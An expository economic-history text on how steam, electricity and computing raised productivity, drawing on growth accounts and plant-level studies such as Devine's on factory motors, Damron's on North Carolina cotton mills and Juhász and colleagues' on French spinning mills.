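Investment collapsed during the Depression, and capital deepening added only 0.15 percentage points a year to American growth between 1929 and 1941. Labour productivity still rose by about 2.5 per cent a year. The economic historian Alexander Field called the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century and estimated TFP growth outside farming at 2.31 per cent a year. He later raised this to 2.78 per cent to allow for the economy's incomplete recovery by 1941.

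Bakker and colleagues dispute the ranking. Field's figures do not fully allow for rising education. With a full allowance for it and a better measure of capital, TFP growth in the private economy comes to 1.86 per cent a year, below the 1.98 per cent of 1948–60 and the 2.21 per cent of 1960–73. They also reject his adjustment for the slump. Field used an unemployment rate of 9.9 per cent for 1941, but the rate was about 6 per cent if people in government relief jobs count as employed. Manufacturing wages also rose by 10.6 per cent that year, which suggests that employers had little spare labour. The published version, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), is a little more cautious, calling Field's ranking unlikely.

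The case against the ranking is strong, but TFP growth of 1.86 per cent a year in a depression is still remarkable. Some firms were probably learning to get more from the equipment they had. The Depression also shut many of the least productive car plants, and railways closed unprofitable track. Closures like these raise average productivity even if no surviving plant improves. American firms also kept replacing old machinery with better designs, so their equipment improved even though capital deepening was slow.

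### The computing surge and its end

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts argued that people had expected too much too soon. Estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the US Federal Reserve, implied that computing added about 0.69 percentage points a year to American growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. The comparison somewhat overstates computing's relative contribution, because statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality but had no such adjustment for steam engines or electric motors. Without the adjustment, the computing figure would be nearly 0.2 points lower but still above steam's.

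Crafts and Woltjer's later comparison includes the surge that followed. All figures are percentage points a year, and only electricity's 0.37 includes spillovers.

| Technology | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 0.01 (1760–1830) | 0.30 (1830–70) | 0.31 (1870–1910) |
| Electricity (US) | 0.10 (1899–1919) | 0.37 (1919–29) | 0.20 (1929–41) |
| Computing (US) | 0.77 (1974–95) | 1.50 (1995–2004) | 0.64 (2004–12) |

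The computing figures cover computers, software and communications equipment, and come from *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013). The paper breaks down labour productivity growth in American non-farm business, again in points a year, to show where the surge came from.

| Source of growth | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More IT capital per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
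| TFP in making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| TFP in the rest of non-farm business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Other sources | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Total | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

Growth doubled for about nine years and then returned to exactly its earlier rate. Roughly half of the rise and more than half of the fall came from TFP outside IT production, which would include the benefits of reorganizing work around computers, along with everything else that made firms more efficient.

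TFP in the rest of business grew by 0.77 points a year more in 1995–2004 than in the two decades before, so after nine years it was roughly 7 per cent higher than it would have been at the old pace. Complements to computers could account for all of that gain or only a small part. Byrne and colleagues cite research that attributes about a fifth of the post-1995 pickup in TFP growth to errors in measuring import and export prices. Unmeasured intangible capital could also have distorted the timing of measured TFP growth.

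The surge ended before the financial crisis of 2008, so the crisis cannot have started the slowdown, though it may have prolonged it. John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, traced the slowdown to industries that produced information technology or used it heavily. He concluded that productivity growth was returning to normal after an exceptional decade. Gordon likewise thought the computing revolution was mostly over.

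Official price indexes suggested that improvement in chips had slowed. If so, the end of the surge fits the idea that people build fewer complements when the core improves more slowly. But Byrne and colleagues found that chip technology was still advancing rapidly, and that the official index may have missed much of the fall in microprocessor prices. Their evidence suggests that users' gains almost stopped while the core was still improving.

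Both could be partly true, because chips can improve in ways that users find hard to exploit. Processor clock speeds largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s, and manufacturers put several processing cores on each chip instead. Programmers had to rewrite much of their software before it could use the extra cores. The core technology was still improving, as measured by the cost of computing power, but an office running old programs might have gained little.

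Software is one complement that these accounts count, at least when firms buy it or record it as an investment. The contribution of software capital fell from 0.27 points a year during the surge to 0.16 afterwards, a smaller drop than that of computer hardware, which fell from 0.38 to 0.12. Firms therefore continued to gain from new software after the surge, at about the same rate as before 1995.

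Byrne and colleagues did not think the revolution was over. They projected labour productivity growth of about 1.8 per cent a year, or about 2.5 per cent if faster progress in IT led to more innovation elsewhere. *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on their paper by the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson, gave a historical reason for optimism. Electrification had also brought roughly a decade of rapid growth and then a slowdown, after which growth picked up again.

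The electricity precedent suggests that a technology can still produce gains after a slowdown. But it is weak evidence that a second wave would arrive if the core stopped improving, because electricity supply kept improving. TFP in American electric utilities grew by 5.2 per cent a year between 1929 and 1941, more than twice as fast as in the 1920s.

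## How factories were rebuilt around the electric motor

Factory owners adopted electric motors gradually. They began with a steam engine turning long shafts, then tried a motor turning the same shafts, then a motor for each group of machines, and finally a motor for each machine. Some skipped a step, and all four arrangements existed side by side for decades. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change using what American engineers and factory managers said they gained from electric motors. They gave these accounts in lectures, trade journals and society meetings between about 1880 and 1930.

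### One engine, one set of shafts

In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the power from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines. Owners had to arrange the machines in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Belts also passed between floors through holes that let fire spread, and the building had to be strong enough to support all this equipment.

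The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working. Friction used up between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped. Workers changed a machine's speed by shifting a belt from one pulley to another. They had only two or three pulleys to choose from, so they often ran the machine more slowly than necessary.

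Manufacturers probably first used electric motors in 1883, and for some years they mostly just replaced the engine with a motor. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one basement motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts, using electricity from a dam upriver. The change left the mill's friction losses, layout and risk of stoppages much the same.

Small firms had the most to gain from switching to electric motors. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), Devine's longer version of the study, reports that a steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower typically burned 7 to 10 lb of coal per horsepower-hour, while a very large one could run on 1.5 lb. Printers also liked the motor's cleanliness and steady speed. But the owner of a big mill with an efficient engine had little reason to switch unless there was cheap water power nearby.

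### From groups of machines to single machines

In 1891, the engineer H. C. Spaulding argued that manufacturers should also use electricity to distribute power inside the factory, with a separate motor for each group of machines. General Electric soon ran its works in Schenectady, New York, this way, using 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 shops. Managers could switch off the motor in an idle shop, and a breakdown stopped one group of machines instead of the whole plant.

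The short shafts could point in any direction, so owners could try new kinds of building. In 1897, the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main block, which would have been very awkward to power by belt. Owners could also close the holes between floors, and many paid less for fire insurance as a result.

Energy savings were modest. The Morris Safe Company estimated that its new plant burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal than an older one with belts throughout. Even short shafts wasted power. In an 1895 test on seven lathes and a grindstone, turning the shafts took 56 to 88 per cent of the power, depending on how many tools were running. Belts still slipped under load, so workers had little more control over a machine's speed than before.

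Unit drive, which put a motor on each machine, removed the shafts altogether. The US Government Printing Office did this with its presses in the 1890s. Separate motors used 12 per cent less electricity per impression than a single motor for the group when 13 presses were running, and over 40 per cent less when only five were.

Most of the advantages of electric drive came from changes in how factories were laid out and run, rather than from energy savings. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so workers spent less time carrying things back and forth. Overhead cranes could travel through the space that belts had filled. Workers had better light and less oily dust, and could adjust a machine's speed without leaving their place. A faulty motor stopped only one machine. A growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts or halting production. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent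 of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drives "even if they required several times the power" of shafts and belts.

The electric motor also became more useful to manufacturers because the machines around it changed. Alternating-current motors were cheaper, lighter and simpler than direct-current ones, but nobody had a practical way to vary their speed. This mattered less in the 1900s, when factories began to use more specialized machine tools, each of which did a narrow range of work at nearly constant speed. Devine is unsure whether the cheaper motors encouraged this specialization or merely benefited from it.

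### Why it took forty years

The table shows how slowly motors replaced steam engines in American manufacturing, and how late productivity jumped. The last two columns are Devine's indexes, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Steam's share of drive capacity | Motors' share of drive capacity | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 78% | under 1% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 81% | 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
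| 1909 | 65% | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 39% | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 16% | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

Manufacturers produced 64 per cent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 per cent fewer hours of work and 8 per cent more capital.

Nobody counted how many factories used each arrangement, so Devine dates the spread of unit drive from indirect evidence. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group motors for many purposes in 1926. Unit drive also often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because a motor that drives one machine must handle that machine's peak load, while a group motor needs to cover only the average. Total drive capacity per unit of capital hardly changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by 36 per cent in the 1920s. Unit drive therefore probably became the usual arrangement about thirty years after Spaulding pointed out, in 1891,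 that a printer could equip a whole plant without shafts or belts. Statistical studies of individual plants and counties have found faster gains.

Paul David's essay *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) made this delay famous by comparing it with the slow payoff from computers. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) restates his main explanation, that replacing a factory that still worked was rarely profitable before the 1920s.

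Suppose, for illustration, that an old factory costs $90 to run for each unit of output, and a new one designed for motors would cost $75 to run plus $20 for the building. The owner of the old factory keeps it, because $90 is less than $95. A firm that needs a second factory has to pay for a building either way, so it chooses the motor design at $95 over the old design at $110. Growing firms therefore switch first, while the others wait for their buildings to wear out. A Maine shoe factory kept its line shafts until 1962.

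In this example, factory owners would still have a reason to rebuild even if motors stopped improving, because buildings wear out and some firms grow.

Designing the new kind of factory also took skills that, as David pointed out, few architects and engineers had. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company began lending manufacturers motors, with free engineering help to install them properly. Toolmakers were slow to adapt as well. By 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. David (2000) argues in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that such adjustments typically take decades with any general-purpose technology.

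### High wages and new buildings in the 1920s

American firms built many new factories in the 1920s, when investment was high and labour had become expensive. More than a million Europeans a year had immigrated in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this immigration, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to prices in general, than it had ten years earlier.

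Employers now had a stronger reason to pay for layouts that saved labour. They also hired more carefully, and fewer workers left. David and Wright argue that these changes and electrification reinforced each other. A stoppage did more damage in a plant where materials flowed quickly from one machine to the next, so reliable, long-serving workers were more valuable there. Meanwhile, investors financed holding companies that ran regional electricity networks, which could supply cheaper power to more factories.

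The improvement was broad, with TFP growth speeding up in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. Output per unit of capital rose in 15 of 17 groups, and tended to rise most where electrification had gone furthest. These patterns suggest a common cause, but they do not show that it was the motor, because high wages also affected every industry.

Other changes came at the same time. Henry Ford's moving assembly line spread widely in the 1920s. It worked well with electric power, but Ford's Highland Park plant used group motors as well as individual ones, so a factory didn't need complete unit drive to benefit. Ford also gained control of his raw materials and shipping, and eliminated over $200 million of inventories in five years. Devine's measure of capital includes inventories, so savings like this raise output per unit of capital even without rearranging any machines.

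Part of the rise in that index also came from factories closing their own generators and buying electricity, which shifted capital from manufacturing to the utilities. But David and Wright cite productivity estimates that count purchased energy as an input, and in these, annual growth still rose by about 5 percentage points between the 1910s and the 1920s.

### Britain, Germany and Japan

British manufacturers electrified later. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, compared with 0.6 per cent before the First World War. Within the later period, it grew faster after 1929.

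David and Wright believe that Britain had essentially caught up with American electrification by the end of the 1930s, because latecomers could copy methods that Americans had worked out by trial and error. But Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, estimate that British and German manufacturers in 1938 were about as electrified as American ones had been in the early 1920s.

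Copying probably saved time, because once somebody has worked out how to use a core technology, others can adopt the method without repeating all the mistakes. But latecomers also began with better motors and power stations than the pioneers had, so their faster progress can't all be due to copying.

In Japan, many small weaving workshops had never mechanized because steam engines were too expensive. Small motors let them replace hand looms with power looms, a much bigger change than rearranging existing machines. Japan is poor evidence about how quickly electrification paid off, because estimates disagree about when productivity grew faster. David and Wright cite estimates that Japanese manufacturing TFP grew by 4.3 per cent a year in the 1920s and 2.2 per cent in the 1930s. Ristuccia and Solomou find that labour productivity grew by 0.4 per cent a year in 1916–27 and 3.1 per cent in 1927–38.

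Germany fits this account least well. Output per worker in its factories grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 1925 and 1938, hardly faster than the 2.7 per cent of 1902–13. Ristuccia and Solomou conclude that electricity may have been necessary for faster productivity growth in this period but was not sufficient. They also date the start of faster American productivity growth to about 1906, well before the 1920s boom, which suggests that some of the gains came while group motors were still standard.

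David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, suggest that American high schools may also have helped by supplying workers who could easily learn new factory routines, while British apprenticeships declined without an adequate replacement. They warn against using the history of electricity to predict when computers will bring gains, because the pace depends on public policy and private decisions that nobody has made yet.

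### How much of the gain came from redesign

Motors and power stations both improved between 1900 and 1930, but power stations had much more room to improve. Devine puts the full-load efficiency of factory motors in 1900–20 at 77 to 90 per cent, so even a perfect motor could not have saved much electricity. Makers could still produce motors more cheaply, and American makers of electrical machinery did become more productive in the 1920s.

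Utilities, meanwhile, replaced steam engines with turbines, which were cheaper to build and became more economical as they got larger. Turbine capacity in American utilities rose from 119 megawatts in 1902 to 17,072 in 1927. The table gives Devine's estimates of the share of the fuel's energy that reached the machines at full load.

| Source of power | Arrangement | Energy reaching the machines |
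|---|---|---|
| Factory's steam engine | Line shafts | 3–8% |
| Factory's own generator | Group motors | 3–6% |
| Factory's own generator | One motor per machine | 5–8% |
| Electric utility | Group motors | 5–9% |
| Electric utility | One motor per machine | 10–12% |

A factory that already had a motor on every machine could use its fuel 50 to 100 per cent more efficiently by buying electricity from a good utility, without changing anything on the factory floor. David and Wright report that electricity rates fell substantially in real terms from about 1914–17.

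The direct savings from cheaper power were small. Fuel or purchased electricity usually made up 0.5 to 3 per cent of a manufacturer's production costs, so halving that bill would have cut total costs by 1.5 per cent at most. Even if driving the machines had become free, including the motors and their upkeep, total costs would have fallen by less than 10 per cent, probably by about 5. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing rose by 5.3 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929, or about two-thirds over the decade. Halving energy costs would explain about 3 per cent of that rise.

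In 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarized reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. They often found that output rose by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers, though the Government Printing Office reported 15 per cent. These reports are good evidence of how electrification raised output, because managers in different trades independently described the same improvements. They are much weaker evidence of the size of the average gain, because managers with disappointing results had less reason to speak at engineering meetings, and Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors.

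We can still use the reports to set rough limits on how much redesign contributed to productivity growth. If every American factory had switched from shafts to individual motors during the 1920s and gained 20 to 30 per cent, redesign would explain between a third and a half of the decade's growth. That is too high, because many factories had switched earlier and others never did. If only the quarter of drive capacity that moved to electricity in that decade brought such gains, redesign would explain about a tenth, but this leaves out factories that replaced group motors with individual ones.

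The growth accounts give conflicting estimates of spillovers, which imply a similar range, from about a tenth to nearly a half. A quarter seems a reasonable guess for redesign around the motor, or more if we also credit the motor with part of the assembly line.

Cheaper electricity probably mattered more because it let more factories afford to convert than because of what it saved each one. In 1909, manufacturers generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, so many large firms didn't depend on a utility. Many small firms could not afford a power plant and had rented space in buildings with a shared shaft. If motors and power stations had stopped improving in 1905, large firms could have kept building factories with a motor on every machine, but many small firms would have had to keep using shafts.

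The Depression makes it hard to tell when the gains from redesign would have run out. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by about 2 per cent a year from 1929 to 1937, compared with 5.6 per cent in the 1920s. Owners may have been running out of factories worth rebuilding, but many also had little money to rebuild and too few customers to justify the expense.

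## Plant and county data on steam, electricity and cotton mills

National figures average the factories that use a new technology with those that don't. When factories adopt it a few at a time, a gain that each factory makes immediately can look like slow learning in the national figures, as with the thousand bakeries that moved their mixers over a decade. Records of individual plants and counties help distinguish slow learning from slow adoption.

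### Electricity near cheap water power

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses census figures for 142 industries in 134 US urban areas between 1890 and 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a hydroelectric plant got cheap power first. Industries that already used a lot of power in 1890 had the most to gain.

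The comparison is between industries that used a lot of power, such as ice making, and industries that used little, such as cigar making. It measures how much faster productivity grew in ice making than in cigar making in a city within 70 km of a large hydroelectric plant, then subtracts the same difference for a city farther away. This removes any progress that ice makers were making everywhere and any general advantage of the first city.

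By 1900, being near a power plant had raised labour productivity in an industry that needed a lot of power by 4 per cent relative to one that needed little. The difference grew to about 11 per cent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. There was no such difference in 1880, before factories had electricity.

These gains came much earlier than the standard account of electrification suggests. But when Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationwide, ignoring location, they too found no clear benefit until 1930. Most factories were too far from cheap electricity. The average industry had 0.07 electric horsepower per worker in 1900, 0.5 in 1910 and 1.8 in 1940. In 1947, the price manufacturers paid for electricity still depended on where they were.

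Factories near the plants also reorganized. Within about a decade of getting electricity, industries that used a lot of power had more capital per worker, a smaller share of skilled craftsmen and a larger share of production workers. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the price or absence of electricity, rather than the difficulty of reorganizing.

That conclusion may be slightly too strong. More than half of the 11 per cent gain came after 1900, even in places with cheap power. Some of that later growth must have come from more factories electrifying, but some could have come from early adopters learning to use their motors better. The data cover whole industries within a county, so they can't separate these two effects.

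The size of the gain is less certain than its timing. The estimates imply that 1 per cent more electric power per dollar of value added raised labour productivity by 1.5 per cent. That is a very large effect for an input that usually made up only a few per cent of production costs, so either the new layouts were very valuable or being near a hydroelectric plant helped these industries in other ways.

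Prices also complicate the productivity results. Output per worker rose mainly where firms were already large in 1890. Where firms were small, output and employment grew together, and output per worker did not change significantly until 1940. Fiszbein and colleagues measure productivity by the value of output rather than its quantity, so wider profit margins would look like higher productivity. They suspect that large firms kept their prices up when their costs fell.

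The implications of these results for a technology whose core has stopped improving depend on whether power lines count as part of the core. If the core is just the motor, the long-distance grid was a complement, and much of the national delay was spent waiting for it. If the core is the whole electricity supply, it was still improving, and the gains would have stayed near the rivers if that improvement had stopped in 1900.

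### Cotton mills before and after electrification

The federal government destroyed the plant-level census records for the early twentieth century, but North Carolina published its own factory reports. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, used those reports to follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. Over that period, the share of the state's textile mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent.

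Damron compared the change in each mill's productivity after it electrified with the change over the same years at mills that did not electrify. Electrification raised labour productivity by about 10 per cent and total factor productivity (TFP) by about 9 per cent. Electrified mills had more power and more spindles per worker, but because TFP rose nearly as much as labour productivity, the extra equipment explains little of the gain. The mills also did not start making better cloth or running more night shifts. Damron concludes that the owners must have rearranged their machines.

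This is inferred from what remains unexplained, since the reports did not describe layouts, but two other results support it. The best-paid men and women in electrified mills earned 3 to 5 per cent more, while the lowest wages did not change, as we would expect if better layouts mainly reduced unskilled carrying work. Mills that used only electricity also produced about 11 per cent more per worker than mills with none, while mills that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1 per cent more. But this second comparison is between different mills, so the fully electric ones may have been newer or better run.

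The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the main estimate. Following the same mill over time removes the effect of any permanent advantage, such as a good location, but not the effect of other changes that came with the motors, such as a new manager who bought them and also improved the rest of the mill. A mill's initial productivity did not predict when it would electrify, which is somewhat reassuring.

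A gain of 9 or 10 per cent is well below the 20 to 30 per cent that manufacturers reported to Professor Crocker in 1901. If every American factory had electrified during the 1920s and raised its TFP by 9 per cent, that would explain only about a sixth of the decade's TFP growth in manufacturing. Cotton mills may have been unusual, though, and following existing mills leaves out the gains available only in a new building. In other North Carolina industries, the productivity advantage of electrified factories shrank by more than half when Damron looked only at changes within the same factories. He thinks this is because old buildings limited what owners could do. It could also mean that better factories were more likely to electrify.

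New mills had an easier choice, and after 1915 the large majority opened with electricity. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, only 19 did not use it. Three of those had bought an old factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity. Among existing mills, those with steam engines were more likely to electrify than those with water wheels, which cost very little to run once paid for.

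### Why water mills kept their wheels

A miller can't take apart a dam and millpond and sell them, so the money spent building them is a sunk cost. Like the factory owners who kept their old buildings, a miller with a working wheel can carry on without buying anything, while someone opening a new mill has to pay for a wheel or an engine.

Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Gaining Steam*, measured the effect of this difference with 80,000 records of American flour and lumber mills from the 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880 censuses. They matched the records by hand to follow mills from one census to the next. Steam and water both turned a shaft, and the rest of the work stayed much the same, so a miller could switch from water to steam without reorganizing the mill. These mills are therefore a useful test of how slow adoption can be when there is little to learn.

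New mills were about four times as likely to use steam as surviving mills that had started with water. Over the period, steam's share rose from 29 to about 47 per cent among new mills, and from 8 to about 12 per cent among the surviving water mills.

The problem persisted as old mills closed, because new millers kept choosing water. Only 2 per cent of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that steam lowered the cost of each extra unit of output by 9 per cent but tripled the fixed costs of running a mill. Steam therefore suited large mills, and many new mills were small. Some of these grew until steam would have been the better choice, but by then their owners had sunk money into a dam. Hornbeck and colleagues call this pattern recurring lock-in. In 1850, about a third of the mills whose owners would have chosen steam if starting afresh were still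 using water.

Counties whose rivers were poorly suited to water power had fewer mills tied to it, and their milling grew faster once steam was an alternative. Hornbeck and colleagues calculated each county's potential water power from the flow and fall of its rivers, then compared otherwise similar counties. Where this potential was one standard deviation lower (a typical difference between counties), the number of mills grew by 22 per cent more in the 1850s, and their revenue by 21 per cent more.

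They then built a model of the industry to estimate the delay. If millers had been able to switch to steam without losing their investment in water power, 30 per cent of mills would have used steam by 1854. If switching had been impossible, reaching that share would have taken until 1877, 23 years later. Actual adoption was roughly halfway between the two. The estimated cost of switching was only about two months of a mill's revenue, so a modest cost to each owner can slow a whole industry for many years.

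Steam was getting cheaper throughout. In the model, an engine at first costs 2.4 times as much as water power but eventually costs less, and this fall in cost drives the spread of steam. The 23 years therefore don't indicate how long an unchanged engine would have taken to spread.

In another simulation, Hornbeck and colleagues assumed that two power sources never improve and eventually share the market equally. The newer source took 16 years to get close to its final share when it had the higher fixed cost, but only a year when it had the lower one. They suggest that large language models resemble the second case, because small firms can start using them without a large investment. That seems right about access, but the simulation leaves out the time it takes to reorganize, because the mills hardly had to reorganize.

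The model's estimate of what the delay cost is much more speculative than the evidence that millers rarely switched. Revenue in counties with poor rivers grew about twice as fast, relative to other counties, as the mills' own gains from steam could explain. Hornbeck and colleagues attribute the rest to local know-how, since each new steam mill gave mechanics more practice and made steam more productive for neighbouring mills. If they are right, letting millers sell their water equipment in 1850 would have brought a net gain worth about 11 per cent of the industry's output. Without this benefit to neighbours, the same policy would have lost money. The 11 per cent is uncertain because the model would also count anything else that helped these counties as know-how.

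### A better engine and the move to the cities

In the mid-nineteenth century, George Corliss of Providence, Rhode Island, developed a steam engine that automatically adjusted how long steam entered the cylinder on each stroke. Customers testified that it cut their fuel bills by a third or more. It also kept a steady speed when the load changed, so fewer threads broke in cotton mills, and it could handle the sudden heavy loads of an iron-rolling mill.

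Rosenberg and Trajtenberg (2001), in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, argue that the Corliss steam engine helped free American manufacturers from having to locate near rivers. Their main source is Corliss's 1869 petition to Congress for a patent extension, which lists 257 buyers with their locations and the horsepower of their engines. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg compare these buyers with 4,716 water-powered sites in the north-eastern states.

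Corliss engines went overwhelmingly to towns and cities. Of the 87 places on the list, 95 per cent were urban, compared with 26 per cent of all American towns. The engines also allowed larger plants, because they averaged about 100 horsepower, against 30 for all steam engines. Counties with more Corliss engines in 1870 gained more population by 1900, but those with more water power did not.

One weakness is the sample, which includes only customers willing to support the petition and covers about a quarter of the horsepower of all Corliss-type engines. Providence had the most buyers, perhaps because Corliss lived there, so Rosenberg and Trajtenberg ran their analysis both with and without it. A more serious problem is that manufacturers may have put large engines in cities that were about to grow anyway. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg tried to allow for this by first modelling where the engines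 went, using each county's population, wealth and education in 1850, but these figures can't capture everything that made a city promising. Population growth is also only an indirect sign of productivity.

If this account is right, a complement to steam power, the city factory, depended on further improvement in the engine itself. City factories had advantages, including nearby workers, customers and suppliers, but many New England manufacturers could not benefit from them until steam could compete with the region's plentiful water power. Steam overtook water there only in the mid-1880s, more than twenty years later than in the rest of the country. If engines had stopped improving in 1840, many New England factories might have stayed beside rivers.

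The Corliss steam engine's effects continued for decades after it was designed. At the end of the nineteenth century, Corliss-type engines still supplied 46 per cent of the steam power in American manufacturing, and factories were still moving to cities. Lower prices may explain part of this, because many other firms began making the engine after Congress refused to extend its patent in 1870.

Rosenberg and Trajtenberg also looked for inventions that the engine had prompted in the industries that used it. They found repeated claims that it had helped textile makers produce finer cloth and design better mills, but no conclusive evidence. Von Tunzelmann had similar trouble finding textile inventions that came from steam in Britain. The evidence that users of steam engines moved and expanded is much better than the evidence that they invented things, although economic theory gives such inventions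 a central place.

### Learning how to build a cotton mill

French cotton spinning gives better evidence of the value of organization because its machines changed less. British inventors developed the main types of spinning machine in the 1760s and 1770s, and the next major type did not spread widely until the 1840s. In between, makers gradually improved the existing machines.

Before spinning machines, women spun cotton at home. The machines needed water power and close supervision, so spinning moved into mills, and nobody knew how to design one. The owner had to decide where to put each machine, how to carry power to every floor, how to let in enough daylight and how to stop the vibration from damaging the walls. Deciding what to pay each worker was also difficult, because one person's output depended on everyone else in the line.

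*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) uses government surveys of 340 French spinning mills in 1806 and 528 around 1840. In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile. By 1840, the ratio was 3.2. Productivity had grown by 3.9 per cent a year at the 10th percentile and 1.0 per cent a year at the 90th.

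Average output per worker more than doubled. Juhász and colleagues report the increase as 82 per cent because they measured it as a difference in logarithms.

The study compares spinning with metallurgy and paper milling, which also adopted new machinery in these years but had been organized in plants for centuries. In both of these industries, productivity rose among plants at all levels of productivity instead of mainly at the bottom. The table also gives two measures of survival to 1840.

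| | Cotton spinning | Metallurgy | Paper milling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of first survey | 1806 | 1811 | 1794 |
| Average productivity growth per year | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| Plants that survived to 1840 | 5% | 38% | 12% |
| Places with a single plant that still had one in 1840 | 13% | 53% | 25% |

Almost all the improvement at the bottom of the spinning industry came from bad mills closing and better ones opening. An owner who had put up a badly designed building could do little to fix it, and the last row suggests that other spinners seldom wanted to take it over.

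Floor plans survive for 59 French mills, and they show owners converging on a design. Mills built before 1820 had up to seven floors and ranged from long and narrow to square. Later ones mostly had about three floors and were roughly twice as long as they were wide. The surviving plans are probably from the larger and better-known mills, so early designs may have varied even more.

In 1806, cotton mills younger than the median age of three years were 58 per cent more productive than the rest. The advantage remained when Juhász and colleagues allowed for the type of machine and the number of spindles per worker. This suggests that owners had not mainly been learning to run their machines, since the oldest mills should then have been the most productive. By 1840 the younger mills' advantage had disappeared, which suggests that there was little left to learn about laying out a mill for the machines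 of the time.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much organization contributed to growth. If the best mills' growth of 1.0 per cent a year reflects better machines and general progress, the remaining 1.4 per cent a year came from the rest of the industry catching up with them, a rise of about 60 per cent over 34 years. The true figure could be higher, because the best mills were surely improving their organization too. It could be lower if the worst mills of 1806 had poor machines as well as poor layouts, although the pattern holds when Juhász and colleagues leave out every mill that used the oldest type of machine.

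The data also cover only two points in time. The 1806 survey recorded quantities of yarn, so Juhász and colleagues had to estimate each mill's revenue from a price list. Careless answers in 1806 would exaggerate how much productivity varied between mills that year, but similar surveys of metallurgy and paper milling do not show the same long tail of very unproductive plants. War and blockade disrupted French cotton in these years, though the pattern holds in comparisons of mills within the same region.

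Thirty-four years probably understates how long the learning took, because France had help from Britain. British spinners began building mills around 1770, and the historian Sidney Pollard thought their design had become more or less standard by about 1830.

### New plants, old plants and an unchanged core

In France, North Carolina and the American flour and lumber trades, much of the improvement came from new plants rather than from old ones that changed how they operated. A study that follows the same factories for years will therefore miss some of the value of complements. Gains made while the core technology is not improving would also depend on how easily new firms can open and badly organized ones can close.

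If the core technology stopped improving, gains from adoption would probably slow more than gains from better organization. Steam and electricity spread largely because power became cheaper or reached more places, so their adoption would have slowed if those improvements had stopped. French spinners could still have copied a better floor plan even if nobody had improved a spinning machine after 1806.

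## Computers, reorganized firms and hidden investment

Computers improved much faster than French spinning machines had. Their quality-adjusted price fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year for decades, so firms were reorganizing around a core that kept getting better. Economists have tried to isolate the value of that reorganization by comparing firms and asking why investors pay so much for those that own a lot of computers.

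### Returns over one year and over seven

In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) followed about 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They estimated the value of each firm's computer hardware from a survey company's records of equipment at thousands of sites. They then compared growth in that value with growth in the firm's productivity over periods of one to seven years.

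The table gives their estimates as elasticities. An elasticity of 0.01 means 1 per cent more computer capital went with 0.01 per cent more output. The computers cost the firms about 1 per cent of the value of their output each year, so at 0.01 the computers just paid for themselves, and at 0.02 they brought in twice what they cost. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of an estimate.

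| Years compared | Elasticity | Standard error | Elasticity after allowing for industry and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.004 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

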